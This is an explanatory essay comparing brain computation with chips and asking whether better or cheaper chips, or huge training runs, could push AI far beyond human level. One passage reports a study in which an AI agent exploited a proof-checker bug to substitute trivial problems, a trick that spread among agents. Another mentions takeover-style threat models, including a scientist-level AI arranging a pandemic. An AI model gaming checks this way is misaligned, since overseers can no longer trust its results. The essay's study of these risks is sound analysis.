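# How far above human level AI could go through better chips, cheaper chips or one very large training run

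## What the question asks, and how machines are compared with brains

A human-level AI system would be about as capable as one ordinary person across most thinking tasks. Several companies are trying to build one. How much further capability could go after that is a separate question. AI might rise far above human level and beat large groups of experts at nearly all thinking tasks, or it might stall not far above the people who built it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a superintelligent system as one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The system must also take no more than a tenth of the time. A program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else falls well short of this standard.

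Three routes might lead to AI far above human level. The most familiar is better chips. Moore's law is the long trend of transistor counts doubling about every two years, though people use the name loosely for all steady gains in chips. Such gains face at least one physical limit, the Landauer limit, which is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. Chips could also become cheaper without becoming better, through cheaper production methods or an alternative to today's lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light and now needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. The third route is one very large training run, a single continuous computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. After the run, the system would learn continuously, making lasting improvements from experience while in use.

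Each route may have a capability ceiling, a level beyond which it brings no further useful gain. The limit could be physical, economic or set by the task itself, as in noughts and crosses, where perfect play cannot be improved. Chips are needed to run models as well as to train them. Inference compute is the computation a trained model needs when people use it, including any reasoning it does before answering. Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the operations needed for a result counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

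Threat models, the accounts researchers give of how AI could cause a catastrophe, depend on the answer because many of them feature a system that outwits every institution trying to stop it. If AI capability peaks near the level of the best human scientists, those accounts become much less plausible, but AI could still cause some catastrophes if Byrnes (2023) is right. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that one or a few systems able to do innovative science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new deadly pandemic.

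### Putting a brain into FLOP/s

Comparing a machine with a brain requires a common unit, usually the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer performs each second. A brain-equivalent is the computing power assumed to match one human brain, and estimates of it differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The fullest attempt at an estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most counts signals between brain cells. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), lays out the steps. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, which send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions, called synapses. A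 typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, a lower rate than many earlier estimates assumed. So between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.

Each arrival then gets a price in arithmetic. One FLOP pays for a simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

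He thinks this much computation plausibly covers learning too, partly because many learning processes are slow. The brain's other chemical and electrical signals may well matter to what it can do, but he doubts they add much to the total, since they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He presents these as loose numbers and notes that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Estimates from other methods vary widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations per second, which scales up to 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for a whole brain, while more recent neural networks that predict the retina's output scale up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.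 One very detailed network model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹.

The Landauer limit gives a rough upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7×10²¹ bit erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain's processing is equivalent to at most 7×10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than this.

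Byrnes does the same multiplication with smaller numbers, preferring 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ and one FLOP per spike to a hundred. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, mainly because he thinks simulating neurons is an inefficient way to run the neurons' algorithm. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, but doing it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take orders of magnitude longer. He guesses that writing the brain's algorithm directly in software would reduce the computation needed by something like a factor of 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for the figure. A gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card performs about 8×10¹³ FLOP/s. In January 2023 Byrnes gave 75% odds that one such PC would be enough for a von Neumann-level system at human speed, once researchers had known the algorithm for a few years and made it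 efficient.

He later corrected the part of his case that concerned memory. He had argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, little enough for the card to read through a hundred times a second. In June 2024 he called that claim shaky and raised the limit to 100 gigabytes because of Kim Peek, a savant who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also conceded that he had been sloppy about the difference between the information a brain usefully stores and the spare capacity it may need to learn. He kept the 75%. That is a bit generous, because he had assumed a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 100 gigabytes would not fit. He answers that he had left plenty of slack elsewhere, and that clever researchers would find ways round a memory shortage.

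### Memory instead of arithmetic

Some critics think FLOP/s is the wrong unit. A machine also needs enough memory to hold the numbers it works on and enough bandwidth (bytes moved per second) to deliver them to the processor. Carlsmith concedes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store every synapse in a brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step. The chipmaker NVIDIA also tells its customers that peak FLOP/s alone do not determine how modern AI workloads perform.

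Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brain efficiency, makes the sharpest version of the objection in a reply to Byrnes. He accepts that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. But the brain's connections are sparse, and a graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers, so most of its operations would be multiplications by zero. Including those operations, Cannell estimates that matching the brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Bandwidth is an even tighter constraint. A model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need to move about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 graphics card moves 10¹², so the model would need about a hundred cards.

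Byrnes replies that most of what a person knows is inactive at any given moment (this is why people need their memories jogged), so a machine need not keep reading all of it. Cannell answers that a circuit that stores information compactly has to do more work to retrieve it. They are disagreeing about software nobody has written. Cannell's figures apply if a human-level system must copy the brain's sprawling layout, and Byrnes's apply if it can store the same knowledge compactly without much extra work. New chips have not solved the problem. Cannell complained that chips of 2022 did roughly 1,000 operations for every byte they fetched, and NVIDIA's current Rubin chip still does about 900.

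### What one gigawatt holds

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip at 17.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s in an eight-bit number format and fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the site. Ten such sites would use a gigawatt and hold 400,000 chips, providing 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, with about 1.2×10¹⁷ bytes of fast memory and 8×10¹⁸ bytes a second of bandwidth.

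| What one brain is assumed to need | Brain-equivalents in 1 GW |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (low estimate) | 700 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (central estimate) | 7 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (high estimate) | 70,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (the outer figure) | 7 |
| 10¹⁴ bytes per second of bandwidth | 80,000 |
| 10¹⁴ bytes of memory, one per synapse | 1,200 |
| 10¹¹ bytes of memory (100 gigabytes) | 1.2 million |

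The choice of chip affects the result much less than the choice of row. According to NVIDIA, its previous-generation chip, Blackwell Ultra, does 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws up to 1,400 watts on its own. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, a specification page for a version of that chip, gives 1.9 kilowatts all-in, which works out to about 2.5×10²¹ FLOP/s per gigawatt, a little over a third of the Rubin figure. The number format changes the result by a similar amount. In the more precise sixteen-bit format, the Rubin site drops to 1.6×10²¹ FLOP/s. These are all peak rates, which real software doesn't reach.

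At the central estimate each brain-equivalent draws about 140 watts, some seven times what a brain uses.

The memory rows treat every brain-equivalent as a separate mind with its own contents. But thousands of identical copies running side by side can share one stored set of weights, and a chip can fetch each weight once and use it for many copies. Copies that each kept learning would become different from one another and lose at least some of that saving.

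Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and adulthood. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, called this the lifetime anchor and used it as one basis for estimating when transformative AI might arrive. At peak speed, the gigawatt site would perform that much computation in under two and a half minutes. Across Carlsmith's wider range for the brain's speed, the time would vary from about a second to four hours. The largest training runs have already passed 10²⁴ FLOP.

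### Why equal hardware does not mean equal ability

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, sets out her reasons and disputes them. She observed that many AI models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person meets in a lifetime, and that 10²⁴ FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019. Plenty of companies could have paid that, or a hundred times that, but none had built a transformative system. Byrnes answers that no company could buy an algorithm nobody had discovered. He may be right, but his answer also implies that the companies did not lack raw operations.

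Small hardware can be enough when the task is narrow. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that a program needs far less than an insect's brain to play chess much better than any human. By Byrnes's rough count, a network with under 50 million parameters (weights) can do it, while a honey bee, which cannot play chess, has perhaps a billion synapses. So a count of brain-equivalents does not show which of two systems is better at a given task, or what either could do with the right training.

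Carlsmith makes a related point with an analogy. Suppose the only bridge anyone has seen is made of bricks. Counting them shows how many are enough to cross that river, but not how few a better design would need. If the bridge is steel, there is no clear answer to how many bricks it is "equivalent" to. Carlsmith's numbers are like the count of bricks in the first bridge. They suggest that a certain amount of computing would probably be enough for someone who had the software. They don't show how hard the software is to find, or what a thousand times as much computing would achieve, which is the main question for anyone asking about ceilings.

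### Better, faster, or more

If human-level software existed and each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central estimate, the gigawatt site could run 7 million copies at human speed. It could instead run fewer copies that think faster, or use the computing power for a larger system that thinks better. The evidence for these three ways of exceeding people differs a good deal.

The advantage of having more copies is the easiest to establish. Genewein and colleagues point out that software can be copied perfectly, along with everything it has learned, and that identical copies can share new experience directly. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, which 7 million copies would match in about five days. That assumes the work can be divided without loss, but a lot of work can't be, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones or for an experiment. Copies could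 still change a great deal without being smarter than people. Byrnes noted in 2023 that eight good AI chips rented for under $10 an hour. He argued that even if intelligence maxed out at von Neumann's level, the ability to hire any number of von Neumanns at that price would transform the world.

It is harder to be sure how much faster than a human the site could think. Dividing its FLOP/s by the brain's suggests that it could run one brain 7 million times faster than real time, but that is not believable because signals have to travel between chips. One measure of this traffic is traversed edges per second (TEPS), which counts how often a computer can follow a link from one point in a network to another. The research group AI Impacts put the brain at 1.8×10¹³ to 64×10¹³ TEPS. The best supercomputer of 2021 managed about 10¹⁴, so by this measure it could barely run a single brain in real time.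 Byrnes objects in his lifetime-anchor essay that the benchmark treats nearly every link as running between chips, whereas most of the brain's wiring is short and would stay inside one chip. His own estimate of chip-to-chip traffic is about a thousand times lower, though he warns that he is no expert on parallel computing. If he is right, a large speed-up is possible, but it would be far less than a millionfold.

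Conversions from synapses to FLOP/s have no bearing on the quality of thinking. A better thinker has ideas that others would miss, and it is unclear how far more time or more thinkers can make up for that. Someone with a thousand years might work out what a genius sees in an afternoon, or might never do so. Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems as well as single ones, so their confidence rests partly on running many copies.

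The routes match this distinction only loosely. Better or cheaper chips translate almost directly into more copies of a system, and they make it faster as far as communication between chips allows. Whether they also improve its thinking depends on how capability responds to extra computation. A single huge training run aims at better thinking from the start, and continuous learning would take that aim further by letting the system build on what it learns after training.

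## The case that capability can go far beyond human level

People who expect AI to go far above human level usually begin with the limits on a brain. Biology fixes its size, speed, energy supply and lifespan for reasons that have little to do with thinking. From there the argument takes five steps:

1. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, send its signals through living cells, run on about 20 watts and do all its learning in one lifetime.
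2. Engineers can give a machine more hardware, faster signals, more power and more training.
3. So a machine that has just drawn level with a person still has room to grow, through better chips, cheaper chips or a larger training run.
4. Growth of this kind makes the machine more capable.
5. If the growth goes on for long enough, the machine ends up far above human level.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second at best, and signals between chips travel about a million times faster. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. The third step could fail if chips and training runs hit limits soon after AI reaches human level. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, because someone could accept the first three and still think that extra computation adds little ability.

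Genewein and colleagues support the second step by listing six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with more computing power. A program can take in and produce information faster than a person (today's language models read several books in seconds). It can think faster, by finishing each step sooner or by doing more steps at once. Its working memory can be far larger, and it can memorise much more. It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running. It can be copied perfectly, and its copies can share experience, even by averaging what each has just learned into a single update for all of them.

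Some of the brain's limits may help it, though. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people exchange information so slowly that they have to build deep models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange data freely may never need such models. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

There is also a theoretical reason to think that human level is nowhere special. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, earlier proposed a score for general intelligence:

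Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable task μ

Here π is the agent, V is the reward it can expect to earn on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. The human score has no special place in the formula. The top score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and they get better with more computation. That supports the fourth step in principle. In practice, the brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily, so reaching higher scores could take too much computation even though the scale doesn't stop at human level.

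Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence allows for a collective, since one system could consist of millions of copies. They limit the rival human experts to 2010 technology because people with later tools might build a superintelligence and let it do the task. They also considered a stricter test, which a system would pass only if adding a large group of people made it no better. They rejected it partly because people working with AI might become extremely capable, which would make the test very hard to pass.

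### Ten times a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the past decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

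| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 8× |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | 98× |
| Algorithms | 3× | 243× |
| All three | 11.25× | 180,000× |

Suppose developers could afford to run only 1,000 copies of the first human-level system. If that number grew tenfold each year, they could run 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five, or a million copies at a hundred times the speed. This example is meant to show that AI as a whole could keep gaining ability even if no single model became more intelligent.

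Some parts of that forecast seem more trustworthy than others. In the table, chips contribute the least, less than a factor of ten in five years. Spending would have to rise almost a hundredfold, which is hard to imagine from today's level. If spending stayed flat, the other two trends would combine to give growth of 4.5 times a year, and the 1,000 copies would become about 1.8 million in five years instead of 100 million. That is still a lot of copies, but most of the increase would come from algorithms, whose progress researchers find harder to measure than chip prices. One estimate cited in the paper puts algorithmic progress at six times a year instead of three.

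### What could stop the growth

The same report lists seven possible bottlenecks. It treats all of them as open questions, but describes several as more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

Developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade. They could replace it with simulations, with the results of AI systems acting in the world, or with a model's own answers after it has spent extra time improving them. All three use computation to produce data, so the supply of data could grow along with computing power. But training on a model's own output can also make today's models worse. Money is also a concern, because if progress comes only from scaling, the cost rises every year and somebody has to earn it back. As developers add chips, the chips also spend more of their time passing data to one another, so doubling the hardware may not double the useful work.

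Research may also get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which estimated that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they argue that once AI can do research, more computing power can supply the extra researchers. They say that if computing power grows tenfold a year, it would take little more than a year to run 18 times as many at the same cost. They admit this is a bit generous, because the tenfold growth includes extra spending. Without that spending, the wait is nearly two years, which barely weakens the argument. A more serious limitation is that the extra researchers only help with thinking, and would still have to wait for experiments and factories.

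The present method may also stop producing improvements. Today's models learn mainly by predicting the next item in a huge body of data, and the paper agrees that scaling this up would not be enough by itself. But it notes that developers have already added much to the method, such as practice on tasks with checkable answers, time to reason and the use of tools. The method may therefore develop gradually into something that goes well beyond human level, or it may have a flaw that no addition can fix.

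One such flaw may be what Alexander Lerchner, another co-author, calls the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn concepts that people have already extracted from the world, and they may be unable to form new ones. A model trained on an enormous library of pre-Newtonian texts seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If Lerchner is right, a single system might stay near human level in everything but speed and memory, however many chips it had, though large groups of systems might do better. Even a system that could form new concepts would have to test them in experiments, which take time.

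The evaluation problem is less familiar and could affect every route. Developers need a way to tell better answers from worse ones, which is difficult once the answers are beyond human experts. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) gave a group of AI agents increasingly hard mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although several agents objected and eventually staged a boycott. Training that rewards such tricks makes a system better at fooling the checker, and more computation can make this worse.

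Finally, governments or the public could deliberately slow progress, perhaps after a serious accident. The authors think economic and military rivalry would push against a slowdown.

### How far away the physical limits are

Past trends cannot show where growth has to end. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that the organisation calls rough, addresses that limit more directly. Forethought asked how many more orders of magnitude of effective compute would be physically possible, setting aside regulation, diminishing returns and other human constraints.

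Forethought's estimate for software starts with the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. GPT-6 did not exist in March 2025, so Forethought assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which implied a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, the brain would learn about five orders of magnitude more efficiently than GPT-6. The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution found the brain's algorithms by blind search. Davidson and Houlden, in a 2025 paper that the note draws on, estimate that another 4 to 10 orders of improvement are possible beyond the brain. The total is 9 to 15 orders, and Forethought uses the midpoint of 12.

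The chip estimate has a firmer basis. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule of energy. The Landauer limit allows about 3×10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers to get one eight-bit result loses at least eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for the steps in between:

3×10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

The physical limit on the energy efficiency of chips that erase bits is about 3 million times the efficiency of today's chips. The research group Epoch estimates that current kinds of chip could become only about 200 times more efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory go beyond the limit.

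This calculation uses the available energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000. Collecting all the sun's output would multiply it by another billion.

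| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6, of which 2 with current kinds of chip |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 5 |
| Chip production with all the sun's energy | 9 more |

Multiplying the factors means adding their orders of magnitude, so software alone gives 12. Better chips bring the total to 18, more chips on Earth bring it to 23, and space-based solar power brings it to 32.

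These numbers are so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were badly wrong. A quarter of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth would still multiply effective compute by more than 500,000. But the note measures resources and doesn't estimate how much ability they would produce. The production figure also doesn't account for price. The Earth receives enough sunlight to power 300,000 times as many chips, but that is of little use if the chips are too expensive to make.

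Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. Biology can be very efficient when it has had long enough to evolve. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel molecule in our cells, may be close to perfect, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Brains are newer, and a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. Yudkowsky expects the software of general intelligence, which evolved later still, to be wasteful too. Jacob Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) but rejects it, because he thinks the brain is already close to what practical hardware can achieve.

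Carlsmith's numbers allow a rough check of Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. A brain's 20 watts can power at most 7×10²¹ bit erasures a second. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and each FLOP takes ten erasures, it needs 10¹⁶ erasures a second. That is 700,000 times below the limit, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the factor falls to 7,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much computation one thinks a brain does.

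### Multiplying moderate gains

The case doesn't depend on getting close to a physical limit. One illustration is a tenfold improvement in each of chips, manufacturing and algorithms, starting from the one-gigawatt site described earlier, which holds 7 million brain-equivalents at the central estimate.

| Change | Brain-equivalents | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 million | Human-level software exists and runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
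| Chips do ten times as much per watt | 70 million | Designers can still get half of the two orders left in current kinds of chip |
| Chips cost a tenth as much, so the owner buys ten times as many | 700 million | Factories can make them, and the owner can find ten gigawatts |
| Algorithms need a tenth of the computation | 7 billion | The first human-level software is wasteful |

Together, the three gains would multiply the number of brain-equivalents by a thousand, to nearly as many as there are people. If one of the gains didn't happen, the increase would still be a hundredfold. If each copy needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead, the final number would be 70 million.

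A very large training run uses the chips that the first two changes supply, so it is not a fourth multiplier. The enlarged site could perform 7×10²³ FLOP/s. In a hundred days at that peak speed, it could put about 6×10³⁰ FLOP into training one system, equal to the computation in six million human upbringings. Continuous learning would add to this if what one copy learned reached the others. The training run and continuous learning both depend on the fourth step of the argument, that a system trained on more computation or experience becomes a better thinker.

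Genewein and colleagues find it hard to believe that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would fall short of superintelligence. But numbers alone don't settle the matter, since a billion ordinary people would not automatically be able to do the work of a physics institute. Genewein and colleagues also say that human groups gain a lot from their members' different skills, and that it is unknown how far copies of one model can do the same. They are more cautious about single systems. Chess engines became superhuman through good ways of deciding which moves to ignore, not through brute force, and Genewein and colleagues expect AI in general to need new ideas of this kind as well as more chips. Today's models also stop improving fairly soon when they get more time to think about a problem.

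### Whether anyone needs better hardware

Supporters of the case disagree about which factors matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects most of the gains to come from software. In 2023 he was willing to grant Cannell that Moore's law was over and that the brain was roughly as efficient as Cannell said. He still expected AI to go from human level to well beyond the best people within weeks, too quickly for anyone to build new factories. He thought hardware could probably improve a lot too, but his conclusion did not depend on it.

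Kokotajlo argued that AI should be judged by how well it does research, or any other important task, for a given amount of money and computing power, rather than by its energy use per operation. Aeroplanes may still be less efficient than pigeons on several measures, yet they are far more useful. He conceded that an efficient brain would imply a lower ceiling than Yudkowsky had supposed, and probably slower progress towards it.

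Cannell replied that nearly all recent progress had come from better hardware and larger budgets, and that attempts to measure software progress were mostly mistaken. Cannell was therefore disputing the algorithm row, which has the largest number in the growth table. If Cannell is right and that number is close to 1, five years of growth shrink from 180,000-fold to about 740-fold, and Kokotajlo's version of the argument loses its main support.

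Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes a different case, which doesn't depend on better chips or years of steady software progress. He thinks large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never get far above human level, because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text and is therefore limited by existing human knowledge. He allows that he could be wrong, and expects to find out quite soon. He thinks the right kind of algorithm is the one the human cortex uses. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet people with the same brains as their ancestors on the African savannah invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning algorithm makes these achievements possible and that someone will eventually find it.

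Byrnes, who estimates that a gaming PC could run such a system, guesses that training one from nothing to adult level would take a couple of weeks, spread over several chips. Fitting thirty years of experience into two weeks requires a speed-up of nearly 800, so if one graphics card can keep pace with a brain, about 800 cards would be enough. A gigawatt site holds 400,000 chips, each far more powerful than those cards, so anyone with the algorithm could go well beyond one brain using existing hardware. Developers could add more neurons, run them faster, make the system more curious, increase whatever separates geniuses from everyone else, and merge what different copies had learned. Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as assuming millions.

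The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable algorithm. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he lists a few late discoveries, including wheels on suitcases, and notes that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His best evidence is the brain, which shows that some physical system can learn as people do. This doesn't establish that the algorithm will fit on a gaming card or keep improving with size. He supports the claim about improvement with an analogy to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and making it far better took very little more. But AlphaZero got a definite result from every game, and a system trying to do original science would rarely get such clear feedback.

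Byrnes also answers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano that threatens the third step of the whole argument. The objection is that if speed, size and the number of copies are so easy to increase, developers will increase them before AI reaches human level, to make up for weaknesses elsewhere. A system that matched a person only by using all the hardware its owners could afford would have little room left to grow. Byrnes replies that something must then hold such a system just below or around human level for years, and he cannot think what it would be. His reply works best for the algorithm he has in mind, which would leave almost all the world's chips free. It is weaker for systems that need a large data centre to match one person, because their owners would have to wait for better chips, cheaper chips or more efficient software before going much beyond human level.

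## The case that the brain is already near the best affordable design

In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell compares the brain with chips of 2021 and argues that practical hardware can hardly improve on the brain. He describes two possible worlds. In one, the brain uses a million times more energy than it needs to, so hardware could still improve about a millionfold after AI had matched the brain. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual rate, and much less if AI did the work. In the other, the brain is already near the practical limits, so engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it.

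Cannell's standard for a good design is Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can improve the design in one respect without making it worse in another. His follow-up essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), gives the example of cars, where a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. Engineers can usually improve a young technology in several ways at once, as they did with chips for decades, but improving a mature one mostly involves trade-offs. Cannell claims only that the brain makes good use of about 10 watts, and that a conventional computer with the same power budget could beat it on energy, size or speed only by giving up something else that matters.

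### The energy sum

Cannell starts with the same count of signals as other writers, about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, and divides the brain's power by it:

10 watts ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10⁻¹³ joules per operation

Physicists measure energies this small in electronvolts (eV), and 10⁻¹³ joules is about 600,000 of them. Yudkowsky had put the brain at half a million times below what thermodynamics allows, which Cannell rounds to a million. A millionfold saving would leave each operation with 0.6 eV, or roughly one. (Giving the brain 20 watts instead of 10 would only double this.)

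Cannell thinks one electronvolt is too little for a synaptic operation. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.02 eV per bit, but he argues that a bit held with so little energy flips almost at random. At 0.1 eV it is wrong about 1% of the time, and at 1 eV about once in 10²⁵. So one electronvolt is enough for roughly one reliable bit, but a synapse has to read a stored strength, multiply an incoming signal by it and write back an updated value.

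He also estimates the least energy the brain could use. The more precise synapses seem to have about eight bits of precision. A device that represents numbers by amounts of charge needs around 100,000 charge carriers to match that. At 0.1 eV each, they use 10,000 eV per operation, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Sending signals along the brain's wiring takes another 0.1 to 1 watt. If those figures are right, the brain uses between 5 and 50 times the minimum rather than a million times.

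Chips do worse on this comparison. A graphics chip of 2021 did about as much arithmetic as a brain but drew around 300 watts. Fetching data widens the gap. To imitate a brain, the chip would have to read about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory a few centimetres away, a hundred times a second, which alone would take 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps each strength in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than connection strengths.

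### The dispute over the physics

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), disputing all three parts of the energy estimate. Holding a bit securely takes more energy than the Landauer limit, but a machine could in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit, which removes a factor of about 50. A computer also doesn't have to represent numbers by amounts of charge. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally requires no more than 0.32 eV, about half the energy that a millionfold saving would leave. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its contents any distance without using energy.

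Cannell replied that a computer that recovers its energy this way is a reversible computer, and that he had meant only conventional computers, which include both brains and today's chips. He thinks reversible computers would be bulky, slow and very sensitive to noise, and says almost nobody is trying to build them. But he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This concession is important because it means the limit comes from engineering rather than thermodynamics, so a better kind of machine could overcome it.

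Yudkowsky's simpler objection built on his earlier point about pumping ions. Each spike that crosses a synapse also releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell has to take back up. He couldn't see how such a process could come within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that the signal needs many particles to be precise, because a handful would be lost in the noise. Yudkowsky was not satisfied, since this doesn't show that the precision requires so many particles. Cannell's answer is reasonable for devices that compute with amounts of charge, so the dispute returns to DaemonicSigil's point about digital arithmetic.

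Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel admired Cannell's essay but felt unable to check it, so he offered money to people who could. His announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), drew more than a hundred technical comments. Much of the argument was about wires. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that use energy to copy a bit from one to the next. This gives a minimum of about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) to move one bit one millimetre, close to what real chips use.

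One of the winning contributions tested Cannell's supposed minimum energy loss against a commercially available rigid coaxial cable. When one watt is fed into 100 metres of the cable, about 0.9 watts turn into heat, and standard communication theory gives a capacity of 160 billion bits a second. The loss is under 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below the supposed minimum. This is evidence against the minimum being a law of nature, though it doesn't show how to build a better chip, because the cable is much thicker than the wires on a chip.

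Byrnes, another winner, explained the coincidence with real chips in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a readable signal. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is easier. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage 700 times too high uses about 500,000 times the energy the wire needs. It is physically possible to avoid this waste with a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch. Byrnes knows of laboratory prototypes but doesn't expect commercial ones soon.

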